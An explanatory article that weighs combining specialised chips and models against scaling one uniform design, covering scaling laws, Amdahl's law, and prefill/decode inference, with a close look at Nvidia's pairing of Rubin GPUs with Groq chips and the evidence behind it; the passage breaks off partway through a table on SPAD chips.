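# Heterogeneous specialised components versus uniform scaling in AI systems

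## What is being compared, and what counts as a fair test

Builders can improve an AI system by scaling it uniformly, with a larger model, more runs of one model, or more chips of one design, or by combining different parts and giving each the work that suits it. Uniform scaling has produced most of the large systems in use today. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that graphics processors (GPUs), the field's general-purpose chips, still bring in roughly 80% of AI chip revenue. It is an open question whether combining specialised parts can match or beat uniform scaling at the same cost.

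A *component* is a chip or a model that does part of a system's work. *Uniform scaling* means improving a system by adding more of the same: a larger single model, more runs of one model, or more identical chips. A *heterogeneous system* has components that differ in kind. A *specialised component* does one part of the work better or with fewer resources than a general one, but does other parts worse or not at all.

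A system with many parts is heterogeneous only if the parts themselves differ. Ten copies of one model that vote on an answer are uniform because every copy has the same strengths and gaps. They are still uniform if each copy gets different instructions, such as to write code or look for bugs, because the model is the same. A room of identical GPUs is also uniform, even if half do one job and half another. A mixture-of-experts model contains many internal blocks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, but it counts as one component because its developers train and run it as a single model.

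### How a language model runs

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The training text in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained about 16 billion words, which became 23 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. An *accelerator* is a chip for the arithmetic these models need, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The GPU is the most common kind. *Inference* is running a trained model to get answers from it.

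Inference has two phases. In *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. In *decode*, it produces the answer one token at a time and can't start a token until the previous one is finished. The phases load a chip very differently, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*. During prefill, many tokens pass through the same parameters together, so the chip uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations. During decode, the chip has to go through every parameter to produce a single token for one user.

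Decode also needs the *KV cache*, a store of intermediate results (keys and values) for all earlier tokens, which the chip rereads for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text. By Patel and Singh's figures, Llama 3 70B's cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes for about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for about 128,000. Prefill therefore tends to be limited by arithmetic speed, and decode by memory speed. According to *FengHuang* (2025), decode moves roughly a hundred times as many bytes per calculation as prefill for the Qwen3 model.

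### The case for more of the same

The best evidence for uniform scaling is a set of regularities that go by the name of scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured their *loss*, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, training text or computation. For parameters the fit was

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

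where N is the number of parameters and N₀ a constant. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 0.95. That is dependable and also expensive: at this exponent, halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The fit is a local one, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against treating it as a universal theorem.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also reports that, with the number of parameters fixed, the shape of the model hardly mattered. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. This result bears more directly on the choice between more parts and different parts, because quantity seemed to matter much more than arrangement. But the models were all one kind of network trained on one kind of text, so the result does not show whether two unlike models would do better together than two alike.

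In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) then showed that developers had been dividing training computation poorly between model size and data. Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so under a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by comparing Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with a matching compute budget. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks, and led by more than seven points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

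*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the rule of thumb from that work, about 20 tokens per parameter, still holds even though the original parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15%. But the ratio only gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Developers who expect heavy use now train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

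A poorly proportioned uniform baseline can make mixing look more effective than it is. In 2021, a mixed system that beat Gopher with the same training compute would have seemed to show the benefit of mixing, but a uniform model with a better balance of size and training data could also have beaten Gopher.

The broader argument for uniformity comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while, but general methods based on search and learning then overtook those programs by using far more computation. The essay argues against writing human knowledge into programs by hand, although people often cite it against any division of labour. Its lesson therefore applies to a system whose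 designers decide in advance which model handles which question. It applies much less to one that learns the assignment from data, and hardly at all to the choice of chips, since the winning system in Sutton's own chess example ran on special hardware.

Identical parts also have an operational advantage, because they can stand in for one another. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, recommend keeping a standby spare near the working machines, so that a failure does not force the job to move elsewhere. A spare can cover only machines of its own kind, so a system with four kinds of machine needs four kinds of spare. Peake points out that the same GPU can train a model, serve it, render graphics or run a scientific simulation, so an owner whose demand shifts over time can move the chips to other work.

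### The case for mixing

The case for specialised components is that most tasks contain unlike steps, and a component that suits one step will usually be wasteful on another. The clearest example is prefill and decode in language-model inference. According to Ma and Patterson, both of Google, no GPU or TPU (Google's own accelerator) has yet been designed solely for language-model inference, and existing ones are inefficient at decode. Patel and Singh conclude from their survey that no single chip architecture is best for all workloads. Custom chips are better where the work is stable and the volume is high, and GPUs remain the flexible default.

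Different steps of a task can also call for different models. In *Scaling the Next Paradigm of Heterogeneous Intelligence*, Bertagnoli (2026) gives the example of a program that browses the web using pictures of pages. The program sometimes has to zoom in before deciding what to click. Zooming does not need a strong model, though deciding may. He adds that copying a specialist raises output only where that specialist is already good.

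Bertagnoli works at Callosum, a London company that builds infrastructure for mixed systems, and the fullest theoretical case comes from the same company. *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (Artis, Akarca and Achterberg, 2026) models a team of agents on a circle of skills. Each agent is most productive at one point on the circle and less productive further away from it. A workload is a demand spread around the same circle, and the team does well when its combined output covers the demand. In one simulation, six agents with the same best point scored 0.69 out of a possible 1, while six agents with best points chosen to fit the workload scored 0.94. Shifting those chosen points by just 0.2, on a circle about 6.3 around, lowered the score to 0.81 and so removed about half of the gain.

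In another simulation, the demand had two peaks and the team grew from 2 agents to 25. The mixed team was near its best at 4 agents, and the uniform team needed about 11 to catch up. Much of this difference comes from the set-up, because half the mixed agents started on one peak and half on the other, while all the uniform agents started midway between the peaks, as far from useful work as they could be on the circle. A general-purpose chip or model, by contrast, is passable at most things. Artis and colleagues say that the units are arbitrary, that the simulation leaves out the order in which steps must happen, and that it cannot handle agents who differ in overall skill. The last gap is serious for language models, because a larger model often beats a smaller one at nearly everything. The simulation establishes only that a mixed team needs fewer components than a uniform one if the components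 are narrow and their narrowness fits the demand.

### When mixing pays

Both arguments can be right, because they describe opposite sides of one account. A heterogeneous system saves something by fitting components to steps. Against that saving stand three costs:

- *Coordination cost*: the time, money and lost information that go into dividing the work, moving data between components and joining the results.
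- *Verification cost*: what it takes to establish that each component, and the joined result, is correct.
- Idle capacity: specialised components that stand unused when the work of the moment does not call for them.

Mixing components is worthwhile only if the saving exceeds the sum of the three extra overheads it adds. Only the extra counts, because uniform systems have all three overheads too (identical chips also exchange data, and ten answers from one model still need a vote).

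Idle capacity is the easiest to underrate. Suppose a company has ten chips specialised for prefill and ten for decode, and suppose a general chip does either job at 80% of a specialist's speed. While the work divides evenly, the specialists handle all of it and twenty general chips would manage 80%. Now users start to send longer prompts, and the same number of requests needs fourteen chips' worth of prefill and six of decode. Every request needs both, so the specialised system can serve only ten fourteenths of them, about 71%, while more than half of its decode capacity has nothing to do. The general chips still manage 80%. (The figures are invented, but the effect needs only a shift in demand that the owner did not foresee.)

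### A worked example: one chip, two kinds of work

*Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2008) uses a small model to quantify the choice between heterogeneous and uniform designs under a fixed budget. The model concerns ordinary processors and predates language models, but it isolates this choice well.

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that you cannot speed up limits how much faster the whole job can run. If a program spends 75% of its time in one function, and that function becomes infinitely fast, the program runs at most four times faster. Hill and Marty applied this to a chip with a fixed area of n units, which the designer divides into cores, the separate processors on a chip. A core of r units runs √r times as fast as a one-unit core, so quadrupling a core's area only doubles its speed. A share f of the work can run on any number of cores at once, and the rest, 1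 − f, has to run on a single core.

A uniform chip has n/r cores of r units each. Its speed-up over a single one-unit core is

S(uniform) = 1 / [ (1 − f)/√r + f·√r/n ]

A mixed chip has one large core of r units and spends the remaining area on n − r cores of one unit:

S(mixed) = 1 / [ (1 − f)/√r + f/(√r + n − r) ]

In both formulas, the first term is the time for the sequential work, and the second is the time for the parallel work, which runs on all the cores.

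Suppose a chip has 256 units of area and its work is 97.5% parallel. With 256 one-unit cores, it runs about 35 times as fast as a single one-unit core, because the sequential 2.5% still runs on one small core. With one 256-unit core, the speed-up is 16. The best uniform design has around 32 cores of 8 units each and gives a speed-up of about 51. A mixed chip could instead have 192 one-unit cores and one 64-unit core that is 8 times as fast as each of them. The sequential part then takes 0.025/8 = 0.003125 of the original time and the parallel part takes 0.975/200 = 0.004875, for a total of 0.008 and a speed-up of 125. With the same area, the mixed chip is almost two and a half times as fast as the best uniform one, which has to use a single core size that is ideal for neither kind of work.

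The size of the advantage depends on the budget. For work that is 99% parallel, Hill and Marty give these upper bounds:

| Units of area | Best uniform speed-up | Best mixed speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 | 14 |
| 64 | 39 | 49 |
| 256 | 80 | 166 |
| 1,024 | 161 | 531 |

Here the gap widens as resources grow, whereas it closed in the simulation by Artis and colleagues. This is probably because their score cannot exceed 1, so a uniform team that keeps growing must eventually catch up, while speed has no such limit. Something similar should hold for AI systems. On a test with a maximum score of 100%, enough uniform scaling may erase a mixed system's lead in accuracy but leave its lead in price or speed.

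The model leaves out communication between cores, the scheduling of work and the difficulty of writing software for two kinds of core. These omissions favour the mixed chip. It finishes in 0.8% of the original time and the uniform chip in about 1.95%, so the mixed chip would lose its advantage if handing work back and forth added 1.2% of the original time to its run alone. Hill and Marty also held the parallel share fixed. People who get a bigger machine tend to give it bigger problems, in which the sequential share often shrinks, and this favours many small identical cores. Idle capacity counts against both designs. The mixed chip's 192 small cores wait for 39% of its running time, while 31 of the uniform chip's 32 cores wait for 45% of its running time.

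Nine years later, Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, judged that the prediction had held up in part. Chips that combine a few ordinary cores with a GPU fit the mixed case best; one from AMD had 4 ordinary cores and 512 GPU cores. Hill and Marty had underestimated how many kinds of accelerator would follow and how scarce power would become. Scarce power favours specialised parts because they can be switched off when idle, although their silicon still adds to the cost of the chip. They thought the outcome might depend on whether people could program such chips.

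### What to ask of any comparison

The calculation above is fair because both chips had the same area and both designers made the best use of it. Published comparisons are rarely this well controlled.

The result of a comparison depends heavily on the baseline, the uniform system that the mixed one has to beat. *PACE* (2026) reviews comparisons between teams of language models and single models. The teams beat the single model in 42% of comparisons when it answered once, but in only 25% when it answered several times and its most common answer was used. The single-model scores were the best on record for each test, which biases both percentages against the teams. Whether a second model adds more than a second try by the first depends on error correlation, the degree to which the two fail on the same questions.

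Random assignment is an even simpler baseline for any system that divides requests between a weak model and a strong one. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) notes that varying the share sent to each model can reach any point on the straight line between them in cost and accuracy. If one model gets 60% right for $1 and another gets 80% right for $5, sending half the requests to each at random gets 70% right for $3 on average. A program that chooses a model for each request and gets the same result is no better than random assignment.

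A *matched budget* lets both systems use the same amount of a named resource, such as money, computation, tokens or power. The choice of resource matters as much as the amount. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that many reported gains from teams of models come from uncounted extra computation. On questions that require several linked facts, a single model matched or beat the teams when both had equal allowances of thinking tokens. Teams also did worse in the *PACE* comparisons that match the number of working rounds, by an average of 4.2 percentage points over 18 contrasts. This is weak evidence, because each contrast uses only 20 tasks and the average deficit is less than one task. A budget can also match in one phase but not in another. Chinchilla and Gopher used the same amount of compute in training, but Chinchilla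 needed much less to run. With mixed systems, the mismatch may instead be in training, because a low price per answer can leave out the cost of training the specialists or the program that selects among them.

Much of the evidence for mixing components comes from companies that sell mixed systems, and much of the evidence for scaling comes from companies that sell large models. That is a reason to look for independent replication, but not to dismiss the results. Artis and colleagues treat Nvidia's March 2026 announcement of a system with several kinds of accelerator as validation of their principle. The announcement shows what Nvidia expects to sell, but not what a uniform system of the same price would have done.

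The last choice is what to measure: accuracy, price, delay or energy. A system can lead on one and trail on another, and even two measures of efficiency can rank systems differently, as *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) documents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that Claude Opus 4.1 offered the best accuracy for its token use on three of eight tests, but the best accuracy for its price on only one. Delay can mean the wait for the first token or the wait for the whole answer, and a chip that is quick at prefill shortens mainly the first. Price is the easiest of these to look up but perhaps the least stable, since a seller can change it overnight without changing the hardware or the model.

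## Nvidia's pairing of a GPU with the Groq chip

In March 2026, Nvidia announced a system in which two different chips share the work of answering a single request: Rubin, its newest GPU, and the Groq 3 LPU ("language processing unit"), designed by a start-up called Groq. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia spent $20 billion in December 2025 to license Groq's technology and hire most of its engineers. Nvidia puts 256 Groq chips in a rack called the Groq 3 LPX, which stands beside a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs called the Vera Rubin NVL72. Customers can also buy the GPU rack alone, so the uniform alternative is to use more of the same GPUs.

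### Why memory limits decode

*Arithmetic intensity* is the number of calculations a program performs for each byte it reads from memory. The corresponding figure for a chip is its peak calculation rate divided by its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read memory). If the program's intensity is below the chip's figure, memory bandwidth limits its speed, and the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. Above that figure, the limit is the chip's calculation rate.

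If a model stores each parameter in one byte, processing one token takes two operations per byte, because the chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total. Prefill uses each read for every token in the prompt, so a 2,000-token prompt has an intensity of about 4,000 operations per byte. Decode for one user has an intensity of 2 because each read is used for only one token.

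By Nvidia's figures, an NVL72 rack performs up to 3,600 petaflops (3.6 billion billion operations a second) in 4-bit arithmetic and reads 1.6 petabytes a second, or 2,250 operations for every byte read. The ratio is lower in 8-bit arithmetic, but still far above 2. A long prompt can therefore keep the rack's arithmetic units busy, while decode for a single user leaves more than 99% of them idle.

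Operators reduce this waste by *batching*, or decoding for many users at once, so that one read of the parameters serves everyone's next token. With 500 users in a batch, the intensity of that part of the work rises to 1,000. But each user has a separate KV cache, and the chip still has to read all of them. Larger batches also make each pass through the model take longer, which slows every user's answer. Operators therefore have to trade the total number of tokens a GPU produces against how quickly each user receives them.

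### A model of 31 billion parameters

Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, has 31 billion parameters, which take up 31 gigabytes at one byte each. According to AI Central's *The Inference Stack* (2026), a Rubin GPU reads 22 terabytes a second. At that rate, reading all the parameters takes 1.4 milliseconds. If each token requires one full read, one user can get at most about 710 tokens a second from this GPU, however fast its arithmetic is, and somewhat fewer because the GPU must also read the KV cache.

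The same division gives an implausibly high result for the Groq rack. At 40 petabytes a second, the rack could read the parameters 1.29 million times a second, but the best independent measurement so far is 3,431 tokens a second, or one token every 291 microseconds. If each pass produces one token, reading the parameters takes only 0.8 of those 291 microseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.2.

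The KV cache can't explain the rest either. The rack ran at 3,431 tokens a second with a context of about 100,000 tokens and at 3,382 with about 10,000. If reading the cache were the main limit, a cache one tenth the size should have made decode much faster.

What remains is the time the chips spend waiting for one another. A language model consists of layers that run in sequence. To use the whole rack's bandwidth for one user, the chips have to split each layer among themselves and combine their results before the next step can begin. Tom's Hardware gives the delay from one Groq chip to the next as 350 nanoseconds. In a model with 60 layers whose chips combine results twice per layer, that delay alone would add 42 microseconds per token, even if each combination took only one hop from chip to chip. Several hops in a row would multiply it. (The layer count is only for illustration.)

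By bandwidth alone, 72 GPUs working together could read the 31 gigabytes about 52,000 times a second, far more often than any user needs. Uniform scaling would then be enough if the GPUs could share a single user's work without delay. Nvidia explains that, with very small batches, the fixed time needed to start each transfer can exceed the time saved by dividing the calculation. The Groq rack has faster memory, but at this scale much of its value must come from quicker coordination between chips.

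### How the Groq rack works

A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, the large memory that sits beside the processor. A Groq chip has no HBM and keeps its data in 500 megabytes of SRAM, the small, fast memory on the chip itself. The GPU holds 576 times as much data, but the Groq chip reads its memory about seven times as fast, at 150 terabytes a second.

Each Groq chip holds half a gigabyte, so Gemma 4 31B needs at least 62 of them for its parameters alone. One Rubin GPU could hold the same parameters almost ten times over. A full Groq rack holds 128 gigabytes, which leaves about 97 for the KV cache and intermediate results.

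| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Groq 3 LPX |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 GPUs | 256 LPUs |
| Main fast memory | 20.7 TB of HBM | 128 GB of SRAM |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 PB/s | 40 PB/s |
| Peak arithmetic | 3,600 petaflops (4-bit) | 315 petaflops (8-bit) |
| Operations per byte | 2,250 | 8 |

The last line shows that four tokens sharing a memory read are enough to saturate the Groq chip's arithmetic units. The chip therefore suits decode for a few users at a time, but prefill would waste its memory bandwidth.

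A fixed schedule keeps the delays between chips short. On most processors, the hardware schedules operations and access to links while the program runs. The Groq chip leaves out the circuits for this. Its compiler, the program that translates the model into instructions, works out in advance what every chip will do on every clock cycle. According to Nvidia, one chip sends a 320-byte block on the cycle when it is ready, and the receiving chip uses it on the cycle when it arrives, with no request, confirmation or queue. The chips can also start sending the first columns of a result while they are still computing the later ones.

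The schedule depends on every step taking a known time, so a chip failure disrupts it. At Hot Chips, a yearly conference of chip designers, Igor Arsovski, Groq's former chief architect and now Nvidia's vice-president of hardware, said that if a chip fails during a job, users would restart from a saved state or reconfigure the hardware, as they would with other machines. The Groq chips also have to work with GPUs, which do not run on a fixed schedule, so Nvidia puts a programmable chip (an FPGA) between the two to transfer data.

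### Which chip does what

Nvidia describes three ways to divide a request between the GPUs and the Groq chips. In the simplest, the GPUs do the prefill and hand over the KV cache once per turn of the conversation, and the Groq chips do all of the decoding. The Groq rack must then hold both the model and the cache, so this method suits small models best.

For large models, Nvidia splits decode itself. Each layer of a language model has an *attention* step, which compares the current token with earlier ones and reads the KV cache, and a *feed-forward* step, which transforms each token separately. The exchange between the racks goes as follows:

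1. The GPUs run attention for the new token, with the KV cache in their HBM.
2. They send the intermediate result to the Groq chips.
3. The Groq chips run the feed-forward step, with its parameters in their SRAM.
4. They send the result back, and the GPUs begin the next layer.

The work is split this way because the two steps need different kinds of memory. The KV cache grows with every token and differs from user to user, so it would soon fill the Groq chips and disrupt their fixed schedule. The feed-forward parameters stay the same size however long the conversation gets. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, add that moving these parameters off the GPUs frees HBM for the caches of more users.

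The drawback of this pairing is that data must constantly move between the GPUs and the Groq chips. For example, if DeepSeek R1 produced 400 tokens a second for a user, with one token per pass, each of its 61 layers would have about 41 microseconds for attention, the feed-forward step and both transfers. Patel and colleagues warn that sending tokens to the Groq chips can become the bottleneck when speed requirements are strict. Nvidia's software hides part of the delay by splitting the batch into smaller groups, so that the GPUs work on one group while the Groq chips work on another.

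In the third arrangement, a small draft model on the Groq chips guesses the next few tokens, and the large model on the GPUs checks all the guesses in one pass. This technique, *speculative decoding*, is faster because checking several tokens together takes barely longer than producing one. Patel and colleagues put the usual gain at 1.5 to 2 extra tokens per pass. Only the guesses travel between the racks, so the arrangement needs far less communication than splitting each layer.

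The number of Groq racks a customer needs depends on the model. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) calculated the size of the feed-forward parameters in several large mixture-of-experts models and found that they make up 95% to 99% of each model's file. DeepSeek R1 has 623 gigabytes of them, enough to fill about five Groq racks, or nearly 1,300 chips. Three Rubin GPUs have enough HBM to hold the same parameters. GLM 5, which stores each parameter in two bytes, would need more than ten racks, or about half that at one byte each.

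### The Hot Chips test

In August 2026, Nvidia presented the first third-party benchmark of the rack at Hot Chips. Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures AI services, ran Gemma 4 31B with a context of 100,000 tokens and got a median of 3,431 output tokens a second. The next-fastest public service reached 870. At these rates, a 5,000-token answer takes 1.5 seconds on the rack and 5.7 seconds on the other service.

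Artificial Analysis tested the Groq rack on a private service not yet open to customers, sending 50 requests one after another so that each had the machine to itself. The competing services were public and shared by many customers. Tom's Hardware points out that running a single request at a time gives the highest speed per user that the hardware can reach. The test did not measure how far that speed falls as more users join, which largely determines what each token costs. It also shows little about the pairing, because output rate measures decode and Nvidia describes the tested machine simply as a Groq 3 LPX system.

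The fourfold lead is also not necessarily a lead over GPUs. Nvidia did not name the runner-up, but ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) suggests that it was the Cerebras CS-3, another specialised machine with very fast memory, built around a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. If so, the result compares two specialised designs and does not show how far either is ahead of a well-tuned rack of GPUs.

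Arsovski also showed a demonstration running at 10,996 tokens a second on the same model, more than three times the independent figure. He told the audience that this number was self-reported. In a separate test on coding questions, Nvidia measured a median of 4,767. The independent figure is safer to use than either of these. If the system used speculative decoding, the speeds may differ partly because a draft model guesses predictable text more easily, but Nvidia has not said so.

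Gemma 4 31B was also an easy fit because it is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, and fits into a single Groq rack. In Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Gemma 4 31B*, it scores 19 on the firm's intelligence index, against 44 for Grok 4.6. Customers who would pay for the fastest service probably want a stronger model, which would usually be too large for one rack.

### Large models and the claims per megawatt

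The case for the pairing rests on models with a trillion parameters or more, for which the figures come from Nvidia. Nvidia (2026) claimed at launch that the two racks together deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt. The company later specified that this was for a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with a context of 400,000 tokens, generating 400 tokens a second for each user. The baseline is the GB200 NVL72, a rack of the previous generation of GPUs, so the figure combines the effect of adding Groq chips with any gain from Rubin over its predecessor.

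A comparison with Rubin alone is more useful and gives a much smaller gain. At Hot Chips, Nvidia put it at roughly three to five times for a 2-trillion-parameter model with a 400,000-token context. Even a threefold gain would be large. Tom's Hardware describes these results as measured by Nvidia, but Nvidia's post calls its chart for a model of this size a projection, based on an enlarged version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

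The size of the advantage also depends on the choice of 400 tokens a second. As the required speed per user rises, a GPU must serve smaller batches, and its output per watt falls towards zero. Almost any faster machine will therefore show an enormous ratio near a GPU's top speed, but the advantage disappears at lower speeds. ServeTheHome reports from Nvidia's curves that total efficiency drops as more work moves to the Groq chips, and that GPUs remain the most efficient choice when users can wait.

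The pairing makes sense for serving customers who will pay extra for speed. Patel and colleagues judge that a Groq system on its own is uneconomical for serving tokens at scale, but that fast tokens can sell at a high price. Anthropic, for example, charged six times its usual price for a faster version of its service, according to StorageReview. If few users want to pay such premiums, the Groq racks will sit idle.

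Nvidia also claims up to ten times more "revenue opportunity" from the pairing. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) criticises Nvidia's method of estimating revenue per gigawatt because it leaves out the hardware's purchase price and rapid depreciation, and assumes that customers use every chip all year. Comparing systems at equal power is reasonable when a data centre can't get more electricity. But a system that performs better per megawatt can still be worse value for money, and a large model may need several racks of Groq chips on top of the GPUs.

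Pairing the chips also has a supply advantage that neither comparison would capture. Samsung makes the current Groq chip, while Nvidia's GPUs depend on scarce HBM and scarce production capacity at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Patel and colleagues note that Nvidia can therefore build Groq racks without giving up any GPUs. A buyer who can't get more GPUs at any price may not have the option of expanding with GPUs alone.

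Independent results on large models still seem to be missing as of early October 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open benchmark that it lists as covering DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion). According to the firm's *InferenceX Articles*, Nvidia has committed to submitting verifiable Vera Rubin results. Running one of these models on GPUs alone and on the pairing, at equal power and several speeds per user, would test the claim directly. Customers may provide evidence sooner. Nvidia (2026) announced on August 24 that the rack was in full production and that Nebius, a cloud company, would be the first to adopt it.

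### What happened to Rubin CPX

On September 9, 2025, six months before it announced the Groq rack, Nvidia unveiled a different specialised chip, Rubin CPX, a GPU for prefill on very long prompts. It had 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, which is cheaper and slower than HBM. In theory this was a sensible saving, since prefill has less need of fast memory. The AI companies Cursor, Runway and Magic were launch partners.

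The Groq deal followed on December 24. On March 16, 2026, Nvidia presented the Groq rack at GTC, its annual conference, and the keynote left out Rubin CPX. Tom's Hardware reports that Ian Buck, a vice-president at Nvidia, said at the conference that the company had pulled the chip to concentrate on shipping the Groq product that year. Lockwood infers that Nvidia had abandoned Rubin CPX within about three months of announcing it, and notes that the Groq chip that replaced it solves a different problem, which is speeding up decode.

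Rubin CPX did not lose in a published test, so its fate does not prove that prefill chips are a bad idea. But a GPU already has plenty of arithmetic capacity for prefill, and StorageReview had struggled to see what CPX offered beyond an ordinary Rubin. A prefill chip could mainly save money on memory. GPUs are weaker at decode, so a decode chip could add more.

Workloads were also shifting from prefill towards decode. StorageReview reports that newer models write longer chains of reasoning, which adds decode work, while operators increasingly store and reuse the processed form of shared prompts, which removes some prefill work. Designers have to predict this balance years before a chip reaches customers. The shift was less of a risk for general-purpose GPUs. When CPX disappeared, ordinary Rubin GPUs kept doing prefill, and Nvidia did not need a replacement chip.

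Buyers of the Groq rack face a similar risk. The current chip uses Groq's own links. It did not work with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, at launch, but Nvidia has since added support. Patel and colleagues expect a later version, the LP40, to use Nvidia's NVLink and be made by TSMC. Customers who build around today's rack may find that its successor connects differently, even if the GPU and the Groq chip still divide the work in much the same way.

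### Other companies' pairings

Several other companies have divided inference in the same way. In July 2026, AMD and Cerebras agreed to combine AMD's Helios GPU racks for prefill with Cerebras's wafer-sized chips for decode. According to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*, Cerebras had already arranged a similar pairing with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which uses its Trainium chips for prefill. In June, Intel demonstrated a rack that uses its own Xeon processors to schedule the work, Nvidia GPUs for prefill and chips from SambaNova, another start-up, for decode. The spread of the design suggests that engineers at several companies see the same mismatch between the phases, but it is little evidence of how large the benefit is. AMD and Cerebras claim five times as many tokens per second per watt, but their baseline is a system made only of Cerebras chips, so the comparison shows only what those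 chips gain from a partner that is good at prefill. To show that the pairing beats uniform scaling with GPUs, the companies would also have to compare it with AMD's racks alone.

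## When splitting one request between two kinds of chip pays

If one chip runs prefill and another runs decode, the system must send the KV cache from the first to the second. A chip that handles the whole request skips this step. A split therefore shortens the user's wait only if the decode chip saves more time than the transfer takes.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a prompt has L_in tokens and its answer has L_out. Sending the cache takes a time t for each prompt token, and the decode chip saves a time g on each output token. The split is faster if

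L_in × t < L_out × g

Prefill time does not appear in the condition because the same chip does the prefill in both cases. Rearranging the condition gives L_out / L_in > t / g, which sets a minimum length for the answer relative to the prompt.

Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers. For every token, each layer stores a key and a value, each with 4,096 numbers of two bytes, so the whole model stores about 0.5 megabytes per token. A 1,000-token prompt therefore leaves a cache of about 4.2 gigabits. At full speed, a 25 gigabit-per-second (Gb/s) link takes about 170 milliseconds to send it, and a 100 Gb/s link takes about 42 milliseconds.

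Newer models often have smaller caches for their size. Llama 3 70B has ten times the parameters of Llama-2-7B but, by Patel and Singh's figures, stores less cache per token, about 0.3 megabytes. Operators can also shorten the wait for the transfer. If the decode chip still holds the cache from earlier turns of a conversation, only the new tokens count towards L_in. If the prefill chip sends each layer's cache while it computes the later layers, only the part that arrives after prefill ends adds to the wait.

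### An A100 and a GroqRack

*Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) measured how long Llama-2-7B takes for prefill and for decode on an Nvidia A100 GPU and on a GroqRack, an earlier Groq system with 72 cards.

| | One A100 | GroqRack |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 1,600 tokens | 104 ms | 4,072 ms |
| Decode, time per token, one user | 11.9–13.6 ms | about 3 ms |
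| Decode, tokens per second, one user | 73–84 | 328–336 |
| Decode, tokens per second, 32 users | 553–2,144 | not supported |

The GroqRack saves roughly 9 to 11 milliseconds per output token. Usami and colleagues assume that a link reaches 80% of its nominal speed, so transferring a 1,000-token cache takes 210 milliseconds at 25 Gb/s and 52 at 100 Gb/s. After a 1,000-token prompt, the split is therefore faster if the answer has at least 20 to 24 tokens on the slower link, or 5 to 6 on the faster one, depending on which measured saving applies. These thresholds rise in proportion to the length of the prompt.

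Most answers are well above these thresholds. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, the A100 would take about 2.5 seconds to decode, while the transfer and the GroqRack's decode together would take about 0.8 seconds. The split is slower when a model reads a long document and returns only a label or a yes or no.

Splitting the request is faster than using the GroqRack alone at any prompt length, because the A100 saves at least 2 milliseconds of prefill per prompt token and the transfer adds at most 0.21. Part of the prefill saving comes from software, since the program Groq supplied processes the prompt one token at a time.

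Nobody connected the two machines for this study. The figures for the joined system combine separate measurements with a calculated transfer time. They exclude congestion and the work of converting the cache for a different chip. Usami and colleagues note that there is no standard way to move a KV cache efficiently between a GPU and another kind of accelerator.

The two sides also did not have matched budgets. The study compares a 72-card GroqRack with a single A100 and leaves cost out. The rack can serve only one user at a time, because its memory has no room for a second full-length cache. The A100 produces more tokens in total than the rack once its batch exceeds four users, and more than six times as many with 32 users and short texts. The break-even condition therefore describes how soon one user gets an answer, and a split that meets it can still cost more per token.

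### Chips designed for one phase each

*SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on cost. It presents a prefill chip and a decode chip, each designed by removing from Nvidia's H100 what that phase uses least. In simulations, prefill takes only 17% longer on an H100 with 40% less memory bandwidth, and decode takes 22% longer on one with half the arithmetic capacity.

| | Prefill chip | Decode chip | H100 |
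|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 1.92 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
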